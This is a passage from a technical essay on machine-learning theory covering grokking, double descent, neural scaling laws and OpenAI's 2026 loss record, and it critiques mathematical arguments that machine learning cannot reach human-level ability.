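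Varma and co-authors argue that in a network that groks, the memorized solution forms quickly but needs large weights, while the general solution forms slowly and can produce the same answers with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore gradually favors the general solution. Dataset size matters because each additional example must also be memorized, while the general rule stays the same. Some networks, however, grok without weight decay.

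### How large a model must be to grok

A network can memorize its data before generalizing only if it has room to store them, so one might expect grokking to start at the smallest size with enough room. Song and Ye (2026) tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, using division modulo each of ten primes from 97 to 139. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of all possible problems, with ten seeds for each combination of size and prime. They counted a size as consistently grokking only if all ten runs fitted the training problems before they solved the held-out ones.

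For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 problems. Storing that many arbitrary answers would take about 43,000 bits, which requires roughly 55,000 parameters at the storage rate Song and Ye measured for these models. Some models slightly below this size solved the held-out problems. Models well above it had enough storage to memorize the training set, but they generalized without delay instead of memorizing first.

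Song and Ye then compared how many passes through the data a model needed to solve held-out division problems with how many a model of the same size needed to fit random answers containing the same amount of information. Larger models did both faster, but memorization sped up more at first. By their fits, if the data would fill half of a model's storage, doubling the model's size cuts memorization time to about a sixteenth but generalization time only to about half. Consistent grokking began near the size at which memorization became faster than generalization. Across the ten primes, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.988, though grokking typically began at a size about 32 percent below the prediction.

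The same fits imply that with enough data, memorization is not faster at any size. Song and Ye predicted that consistent grokking would disappear for primes above about 168. That threshold was too low, since they still found five cases at 173, 181 and 191, but they found none at 193, 197 or 199, where the training sets have about 19,000 problems or more. The relationship also held when they varied weight decay, learning rate and the share of problems used for training, but the size of the offset changed, so each setting needs its own calibration. Results for different depths and starting scales were inconclusive, and nobody has yet tested the method on ordinary language.

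Memorizing and generalizing can compete only if the network can represent the answers. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose units raise a weighted sum to a fixed power k. The output of such a network is always a combination of the same k + 1 functions, so widening it past k + 1 units multiplies the number of weight states without adding any functions. In 585 training runs, a simple algebraic test of whether the network could represent the task predicted success or failure 99.8 percent of the time. Networks that failed could not even fit their training examples, and those that succeeded generalized almost at once, without grokking.

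### Predicting the learned rule

Predicting which rule a network will learn therefore requires knowing its training data, starting weights, optimizer, regularization and training time, as well as its architecture and size. Even with all of this information, nobody can yet calculate the outcome for large networks. Without the random seed, the best possible prediction may be a probability, such as the probability that a run learns the correct grammar rule.

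Developers can instead test the finished network, but its score on one test may be a poor predictor of its score on another. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. They tested the 100 models for a range of shortcuts, and the scores on most pairs of tests were only weakly correlated. They concluded that such results describe individual trained models, not the architecture or the training method.

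## How error changes as the number of parameters grows

Nobody can yet calculate which rule a large network will learn, but its average error is much easier to predict. Textbooks long taught that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. The error falls while the model is too simple to capture the pattern in the data, then rises once the model is flexible enough to fit the noise too. On that view, a network with more parameters than training examples should do very badly.

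### Double descent

*Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal, 2019) extended the U-shaped curve of test error to larger models. One model added up N random waves, each with an adjustable weight, and learned from 10,000 handwritten digits. Its test error rose steeply as N approached 10,000, the size at which the model could just fit every training label. With more waves the error fell again, and the largest models had lower test error than the best small ones. The paper named this pattern double descent. A network with one inner layer showed it too. With 4,000 training images and ten outputs per image, its error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 inner units.

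*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2019) found the same pattern in modern image networks and transformers. The peak was highest when some of the training labels were wrong. More wrong labels also moved the peak toward larger networks, because noise takes more parameters to fit. More data moves it in the same direction, so some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Longer training can also move a network of fixed size past the threshold. So the number of parameters alone doesn't determine where the peak falls.

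### Why the peak appears

Even a linear model can produce the peak. Suppose each of 100 training examples consists of p numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them plus some noise. We fit p weights by least squares. When p exceeds 100, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and we take the one with the smallest norm, which is the one gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. Belkin, Hsu and Xu worked out the exact average error for this kind of model in 2019. The noise in the training answers adds p/(99 − p) times the noise variance to the test error when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) times the noise variance when p is above 101.

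| Parameters | Test error added by fitting noise (noise variance = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Between 99 and 101 parameters, the average error is infinite. A single training example shows how the error can get so large. If the model has one weight, the input is 0.1 and the answer is off by 0.5, the weight must be off by 5 to fit it. If the example instead has 25 inputs of about size 1, the model can spread the correction over 25 weights, and the smallest correction that works has a length of only 0.1. Near the threshold, the model has just enough weights to fit the noise, so it can't choose a smaller correction that would also fit.

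Adding parameters also reduces the share of the signal that the model recovers here. The smallest-norm solution recovers on average only 100/p of the true weights' squared length, so with 1,000 equally important inputs it misses 90 percent of the signal. Whether the second descent goes lower than the first therefore depends on how the signal is spread over the inputs. A penalty on large weights can remove the peak. Nakkiran and co-authors proved in 2020 that, for linear models like this one, test error never rises with size if one tunes the penalty well.

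### Is the horizontal axis wrong?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent appears because a single parameter count combines two different kinds of change. Belkin and co-authors had also reported double descent for decision trees. They grew a single tree until it had as many leaves as possible, then added more trees and averaged their predictions, and plotted error against the total number of leaves. The error rose as the first tree grew, then fell as they added trees. But growing a tree makes it more detailed, while averaging more trees makes the predictions steadier. When Curth and co-authors plotted the two changes separately, the double descent disappeared.

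Curth and co-authors propose measuring complexity by how strongly predictions on new inputs depend on individual training answers. For the linear example, this measure is 100 times the second column of the table. The model with 50 parameters has about 102 effective parameters, while the one with 1,000 has only about 11. When error is plotted against this measure, the curves fold back into a U. The objection is convincing for trees and linear models, though they did not test deep networks. It doesn't change the practical observation that adding parameters to a model near the threshold lowers the error.

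Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, also denies that double descent is special to neural networks, and reproduces it with a linear model built on random features. His explanation uses the prior-weighted bounds discussed earlier, which depend on training error and compressed size instead of the number of available functions. Past the threshold, larger networks fit the data just as well and can have simpler, more compressible solutions, so the bound can fall as parameters are added. He illustrates the general point by comparing a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order one, and a 15th-order one with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The penalized polynomial matched or beat the others for every target and every amount of data he tried, so he did not need to fit its size to the problem.

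So older theory allows for double descent, but predicting it is harder because one has to train and compress a network before computing the bound.

Most language models never get near the threshold during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict text. The storage limit means that a model with 8 billion parameters can memorize only a tiny part of 15 trillion tokens. The error curve for such models has a simpler shape.

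### A formula for loss

In 2022, Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of having too little data. Besiroglu and co-authors found errors in the original fit in 2024 and re-estimated it as roughly

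L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

with the loss in nats per token. We can use it to compare the two DeepMind models mentioned earlier, which needed roughly the same amount of computation.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.131 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.98 |

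Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and a lower loss. Even with unlimited parameters, a model trained on Gopher's text would only reach a loss of 1.95.

The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly. Multiplying the computation by ten, split evenly between parameters and tokens, removes about a third of the loss above E, and the next factor of ten removes about a third of what is left.

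### Two recommendations for the same budget

Developers had built models like Gopher partly because of an earlier scaling law. Jared Kaplan and co-authors at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that most of any additional computation should go into making models larger. Under their law, the best use of a hundred times as much computation is a model 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and co-authors recommended increasing both model size and text tenfold.

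Both teams studied transformers that predict text, and both found smooth curves. Hoffmann and co-authors attributed the difference between their results to the learning rate, which the earlier team had not adapted to the length of each run. Porian and co-authors tested this in 2024 and found that the main causes were instead an incomplete count of the computation in the last layer, a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and optimizer settings that did not suit every size. Pearce and Song emphasized how the parameters were counted. The 2020 study had left out the embedding table, which holds a large share of a small model's parameters, and this omission alone could change the curve's slope.

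A scaling law describes how loss changes as models trained with a particular recipe, meaning the architecture, data, optimizer and settings, get larger. Within that recipe, the numbers of parameters and tokens predict loss well. A better recipe gives a different curve and can reverse the advice on how large a model should be.

### What moves the curve at a fixed size

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly recipes improve. They trained six small reference models, fitted a curve from size to benchmark scores, and used it to estimate how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model. If a model with 2 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 4 billion, its "capability density" is 2. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months (3.5 in the 2025 journal version). At that pace, a model can match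 the performance of one from a year earlier with about a tenth of the parameters. The paper gives the example of MiniCPM, which has 2.4 billion parameters and matched Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from four months earlier.

The rate depends on the reference models and the five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Recall of obscure facts, as noted earlier, shows no such trend. A model's density also rises with additional training data, because the reference curve assumes one trillion tokens. By the loss formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 23 billion trained on one trillion. Its density is therefore almost 3, without any improvement in the architecture or the quality of the data. Xiao and colleagues also found that compressed models usually had a lower density than the originals.

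For mixture-of-experts models, it isn't clear which parameter count to put into the formula. In each layer of such a model, a router scores many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.89 for the total count and 1.95 for the count used per token. That difference is more than twice the one between Gopher and Chinchilla. Neither figure is right, since Hoffmann and co-authors fitted the formula to models that use all their parameters for every token.

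The total number of parameters and the number used per token also matter for different abilities. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi et al., 2024) added experts while keeping the number of parameters used per token fixed. The models memorized more and more, but their performance on reasoning tasks leveled off.

Another way to change the curve is to train large models on little data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha, Liang and Hashimoto (2025) trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens, for which the usual ratio recommends about 10 million parameters. With standard settings, adding parameters and repeating the data eventually made the loss worse, but with about 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further, and the researchers estimated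 that the combination needs only about a fifth as much data as the standard recipe. In early 2026, the company Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

For the same data, the same increase in parameters can raise or lower the loss, depending on one optimizer setting. This is a practical counterpart to the result on penalties in linear models.

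### OpenAI's loss record

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. OpenAI did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. The published losses cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase.

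It reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss in nats per token. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks. The scores are for base models, which have not yet gone through the later training that teaches a model to reason and act as an assistant.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the record for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the right token first grew by about 2 percent a year, then by about 17 percent. A fixed recipe with steadily growing computation would have produced smaller and smaller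 gains.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now estimates four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, and notes that the held-out dataset is small. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, but calls this unlikely.

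People also disagree about the cause of the steep stretch. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the steep stretch is catching up, and the rate may not last. That seems plausible, since the record shows little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. We can't determine the cause from the record alone, because OpenAI doesn't publish the number of parameters and training tokens behind each point.

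### Similar loss, different abilities

Models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even though their pretraining loss barely changed. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this one of his main objections to Pachocki's proposal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

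Faisal (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Epoch AI, which created the original index, found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. If the same holds for Anthropic's version, o3 could handle tasks about 20 times as long as GPT-4o could, even though their pretraining losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 was larger than o3 and had a lower loss, but it scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss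 tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do, but no upper limit.

OpenAI's loss shows a break in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a similar one. METR tentatively explains the difference by saying that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, while the loss measures one prediction at a time.

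Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses of the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four, including that it misses advances outside pretraining and that nobody knows its floor, the E in the formula. They add that a developer could manipulate it. For example, a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one. They still favor limiting perplexity as part of a broader set of rules, so the dispute is mostly about whether loss is enough on its own.

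Even without reinforcement learning, the average loss over all tokens can hide whether a model has learned a particular skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and learning it raises the probability of the right token there from 10 to 90 percent. The average loss falls by only 0.0022 nats, a tenth of the typical yearly improvement in OpenAI's models before 2026. A forecast of the loss would have to be extremely precise to show such a small change, and many other small improvements could lower the loss by the same amount.

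Xiao and colleagues had a related problem predicting benchmark scores. Most small models trained for scaling studies do no better than guessing on these tests, so a curve fitted to them alone cannot show where scores begin to rise. They had to add larger, fully trained models to see how loss translates into scores. Researchers can thus use the number of parameters to predict the loss of the next model in a series, but they have to observe the loss at which each skill appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

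## Arguments that machine learning cannot reach general or human-like ability

Nobody can yet predict which abilities will appear at a given loss, but some researchers argue that mathematics rules certain abilities out. Their arguments start from a count of functions, a hardness proof, or the limits of a single forward pass.

### The optic-nerve count

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. People use the term for human intelligence, he argued, and human intelligence is highly specialized. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun replied with a calculation, which we can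 write as an argument:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each one is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) yes-or-no functions of its signals.
2. A brain with 10^14 synapses of 32 bits each can represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions.
3. A general intelligence could represent more than a vanishing share of all functions.
4. So human intelligence is not general but "ridiculously specialized".

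The arithmetic is correct. The million fibers have 2^1,000,000 possible combinations of signals, about 10^301,030, and a yes-or-no function assigns an answer to each one. The limit for the brain is the storage limit bP from earlier, with P = 10^14 and b = 32. The exact figures hardly matter, since a brain with a billion times as many synapses could still represent only a vanishing share of these functions.

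The problem is that no physical system can meet the third premise's standard for generality. A system needs at least 2^n bits to be able to represent every yes-or-no function of n bits. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe stored one bit, that would be enough for functions of up to 265 bits, but a black-and-white image of 17 by 17 pixels has 289 bits.

Nearly all the functions that the brain cannot compute have no short description. Fewer than 2^(k+1) programs have k bits or fewer, so the functions that anyone could specify in 3.2 × 10^15 bits, or 400 terabytes, are about as rare as the ones LeCun estimates the brain can compute. A typical function that the brain cannot compute would take about 10^301,030 bits to write down, so nobody could set it as a task.

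LeCun gave a possible answer to this in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. He said that people seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine tasks outside their comprehension. He gave the example of a gas, whose pressure and temperature we can measure. We call everything else about its molecules heat or entropy, but their motion might have a strong structure that our brains are not built to perceive. That could be true of a particular gas, but not of most functions. A differently built mind might find different functions simple, but any fixed language has equally few short descriptions.

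The same interview has a better argument for specialization. LeCun expects that if someone cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected its million fibers in a random but fixed order, the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Signals from neighboring points in the world would end up far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons mostly connect to others nearby. Artificial networks show a similar trade-off. A fully connected network learns as well from scrambled images as from ordinary ones, but it can need far more examples than a convolutional network trained on ordinary images.

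The count of functions doesn't predict whether the child can learn to correct for the reordered fibers. Specifying the new order takes about 18.5 million bits, and by LeCun's figures the brain can store 3.2 × 10^15, so it has plenty of room for the correction. If the child cannot learn it, the reason is how the cortex is wired, which is a matter of learnability and inductive bias.

### General and universal

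Hassabis conceded that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that a general architecture could in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines.

Taken literally, this is consistent with LeCun's count. Every function of a million bits is computable, because a large enough table can hold all its answers. A machine with unlimited memory could compute 100 percent of these functions, while one with 3.2 × 10^15 bits could compute practically none of them. LeCun accepted in his reply that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could in principle compute anything, but objected that this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems.

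Most people use "general" to mean something between these extremes, the ability to learn many different tasks that actually come up, with limited time and data. Hassabis's examples fit this meaning better than his appeal to Turing machines does. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. LeCun pointed out that people are bad at chess compared with machines because people can't hold a large tree of possible moves in memory. This limits how well they play, but they can still learn the game.

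LeCun is right that no finite learner is universal. This applies equally to brains and machines, so it gives no reason to think that machines can't match people. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 200 times fewer bits than LeCun's estimate for the brain, but the difference is negligible next to 10^301,030. LeCun used the count to object to the word "general", not to set a limit on machines, and in the interview he was happy to talk about "human-level" intelligence instead.

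He doubts language models for other reasons, such as his view that the real world is too complicated to capture in tokens. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis considered the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a proof that learning human-like behavior from data is intractable, meaning that no "fast" method can do it. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. They name the proof after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who attempts the task under ideal conditions.

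1. To build human-like AI by machine learning, an engineer has to solve a learning problem called AI-by-Learning.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method.
4. So no fast method can produce human-like AI from human data.

In AI-by-Learning, each example pairs a situation s, described in n bits, with something a person might do in it. Out of the set B of all possible behaviors, a subset B_s counts as human-like in situation s. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D and has room for a program of at most K bits. She has to find a program A for which

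probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors are human-like, it is 1 percent. The margin ε(n) can be tiny and may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. The method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

Dr. Ingenia also has error-free data, can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and knows that a suitable program exists. Because these conditions are so generous, van Rooij and colleagues consider the real problem at least as hard as hers.

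### How the reduction works

Perfect-vs-Chance also starts with a source of examples, this time n-bit inputs with one-bit labels. The solver knows in advance that either some efficient program of at most k bits gets every label right, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss, and must tell which is true. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe no such method exists.

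Now suppose that someone had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. They could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Run M on the examples with K = k, treating inputs as situations and labels as behaviors.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

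If a perfect program exists, then in at least some of the runs M must find a program that beats chance. If none exists, no program of that size can beat chance by a detectable amount, so M cannot find one. The answer is very probably right in both cases. A fast M would therefore make Perfect-vs-Chance easy, so if Perfect-vs-Chance is hard, no fast M can exist.

This reasoning is valid for a method that has to work on every distribution of examples, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect it.

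### The 10^270 conversations

Gyges describes the proof as essentially a counting argument and attributes to it an estimate of about 10^270 possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation. But the reduction doesn't use that number, and it requires only that situations can keep getting longer.

The figure illustrates how large n becomes in real life. It corresponds to situations of roughly 900 bits, since 2^900 is about 10^271. A method that had to go through every such situation would never finish.

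But a learner doesn't have to go through every possible situation. A black-and-white image of 30 by 30 pixels also has 900 bits, and a network can easily learn to tell whether most of the pixels are white. Gyges makes the same point with phone autocorrect, which doesn't check every possible text at each key press because that would be intractable. Almost all of the 10^270 possible conversations are nonsense, and the ones people do have resemble each other.

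### Which distributions the proof covers

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) raises the main objection to the theorem, which is that D changes meaning. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behavior, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The reduction runs M on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. These may have nothing to do with people, so a method that learns human behavior need not work on them.

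For example, suppose a cipher with a secret key generates the labels. A fast program that contains the key can produce any number of examples, but if the cipher is secure, no fast method can learn to predict the labels. A method that worked on every distribution in the proof would have to break such ciphers, but a machine could hold a conversation without being able to break them.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that machines can learn. The proof uses no facts about people, so one can replace "human behavior" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although a network did it successfully in 2012. The same would follow for the trivial task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale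 from 0 to 255.

The argument wrongly infers that a particular problem is hard because it belongs to a hard class. The theorem shows that every method fails on some distribution, but the conclusion about AI requires that every method fail on the distribution of human behavior. Guerzhoy compares this to calling a particular SAT problem intractable because SAT in general is NP-complete. A fast method can solve that problem if each of its conditions involves only two variables.

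A hardness proof of this kind has to cover a whole class of distributions rather than a single one. If some fixed program produces human-like behavior, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a method that ignores the data and prints that program would succeed very quickly. Nobody knows the program, so the method is useless in practice, but its existence rules out a hardness proof for that distribution alone. To repair the argument, someone would have to define the class of distributions that human behavior might have and then prove that this class is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers the lack of a precise definition of "human-like" a fundamental barrier. A repaired proof would probably also have to deal with inductive bias, because a learner can do well on human data while failing on most other distributions.

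One could try to repair the argument by noting that people can carry out algorithms, including some that nobody could learn from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small, so people usually do long calculations on paper. If the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity when the examples show the running result. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key of a cipher, learning fails for the trivial reason that the necessary information is missing.

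### Decoys and restatements

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that existing AI seems to contradict their theorem. They call current systems "decoys", which look human-like in casual tests but not in rigorous ones. In their view, these systems do not meet even the theorem's very low standard and fail to capture the distribution of human behavior "even approximately".

That is false for written text, where writing the next word is the human behavior and the preceding text is the situation. At a loss of around 2 nats per token, a language model gives the token a person actually wrote a typical probability of about 13 percent, compared with 0.002 percent for guessing among 50,000 tokens. A text of 100,000 tokens can take up about 1.6 million bits, far more than 900, so short situations don't explain this result. Rigorous tests reveal differences between models and people, but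 a system can differ from people in many ways and still do far better than chance.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers cannot get around the theorem by modeling language, reasoning and perception separately. Anyone who could build and combine the parts quickly would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out. This argument relies on the theorem applying to human behavior, so the same objection applies to it.

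Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and colleagues stress that a fast program must be able to sample from D. He answers that this restriction still allows distributions unlike anything people produce. For instance, it does not require ungrammatical sentences to be rare. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to his paper, and their later statements repeat the theorem without addressing this point.

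In their 2025 preprint *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way". They added that the sun would die out before anyone created artificial general intelligence (AGI) by machine learning. In a footnote, they allowed that such systems may mimic people on narrowly defined tasks.

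The version published in a psychology journal in 2026 makes the more cautious claim that the systems cannot "realistically" approximate human behavior in a "domain-general" way. But in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release for that article, van Rooij says that AI systems can never be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition, or even get close.

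Restricting the claim to domain-general behavior makes it more plausible, but the theorem does not support the restricted claim any better, because the mathematics does not distinguish general tasks from narrow ones. The situations in the theorem could be conversations, chess positions or photographs.

The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every function that a small, efficient program computes. Guerzhoy points out that researchers have known about such limits since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that human-like AI is not inevitable just because it is possible in principle, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. Researchers still don't know whether human behavior includes important parts that are too hard to learn from data.

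### From one forward pass to a whole system

Limits on what transformers can compute suggest another argument, which unlike the Ingenia theorem depends on how the machine works:

1. One forward pass of a transformer can compute only functions in TC0, the class that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute.
2. Some problems that require long chains of dependent steps are outside TC0.
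3. An AI system built on a transformer can compute no more than one forward pass can.
4. So such a system cannot solve those problems, however much data and computing power go into training it.

The first premise is a theorem, under the conditions described earlier, and the second is unproved but widely believed.

The premise about whole systems is false, because a model can write intermediate tokens and use them in later passes. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can send information through up to a million layers in sequence. This lets some transformers compute things that a single pass cannot. In the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks once it could reason in writing.

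People need the same kind of help. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human beings as able, in principle, to compute any computable function "aided by pen and paper". Nobody can tell at a glance whether a screen shows 1,000 dots or 1,001, but anyone with enough patience can count them and keep a tally. It would be odd to allow people written notes and time to work through a problem, but to judge machines without similar help.

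Tools further extend what a system can compute. A transformer that cannot compute the parity of a million bits in one pass can write a one-line program that adds up the bits and checks whether the sum is even. The model only has to write a few dozen characters, however many bits there are, and the computer that runs the program does the million steps.

Long chains of steps do create a practical problem, because errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability 0.999 and one error ruins the result, a chain of 10,000 steps succeeds only about once in 22,000 attempts. But if a tool catches each wrong step and the model can try that step again, the model needs only about 10,010 steps on average. Proof checkers can catch such errors in formal mathematics. No comparable tool exists for business plans or historical arguments, so accumulated errors remain a more serious concern there.

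### Mathematics in 2026

Complexity theory also has results on how hard mathematics itself is. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses the theory of real closed fields, which covers statements about adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers. A mechanical procedure can in principle settle every such statement, but finding the proofs is exponentially hard in general, so no machine can find them quickly for every statement.

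Human mathematicians would fail that test too. A worst-case result guarantees that some statements are very hard to settle, but they may be statements nobody cares about. It doesn't show that a particular open problem is too hard to solve, just as the hardness of SAT doesn't show that a particular SAT instance is hard.

In October 2026, for example, the OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had been open for more than two decades. A proof like this requires many steps that depend on each other, which a single forward pass should be bad at. The result does not contradict the theorem about TC0, which concerns only one pass, but it refutes the inference from that theorem to what AI systems can do.

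The refutation also bears on another of LeCun's objections. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun has suggested that current language models are not intelligent, because a system shows intelligence when it solves new problems without prior training. The model could not have looked up the refutation, because nobody had found one before. It had been trained extensively in mathematics, but so has every mathematician who works on such problems.

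Limits on a single pass still matter when a model must answer without writing intermediate steps. Writing steps helps only if training produces a model that uses them correctly, and Kraus and colleagues show that worked examples do not always guarantee this at every length. A system that solves a 100-step problem may therefore fail at a 10,000-step version, even though some setting of its weights would solve both.

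## Arguments that enough parameters will match human ability

Several hopeful arguments about AI also move from what some setting of the weights can compute to what training will find. The simplest one goes:

1. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, and a transformer with unlimited intermediate steps can imitate any Turing machine.
2. Whatever a human brain does, some such function or machine does too.
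3. So a large enough network can learn to do whatever a human brain does.

The first premise is a theorem, and most AI researchers accept the second. But together they imply only that suitable weights exist. A 1995 laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it doesn't learn French, because nobody has given it the right program.

Going from "can compute" to "can learn" requires assuming that a network of practical size is enough, that training can find the weights in a feasible time, and that people can obtain data that single out the right function. Hassabis attached similar conditions in his reply to LeCun, which The Decoder reported.

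With unlimited time, the conclusion is true. A learner could try every program in order of length, each with a time limit, until one reproduces the examples. If the right rule takes 100 bits to write down, about 1,500 random examples are enough for 95 percent accuracy. But there are about 10^30 programs of that length, and a computer testing a billion billion per second would need 40,000 years to test them all, a time that doubles with each further bit.

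The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio pointed out at MIT CBMM's 2023 *CBMM10 Panel* that representing a function of many inputs can take exponentially many parameters. Neural networks seem to avoid this, and he wanted theorists to explain why. The universal approximation theorem can't explain it, because it also covers functions that need exponentially many parameters.

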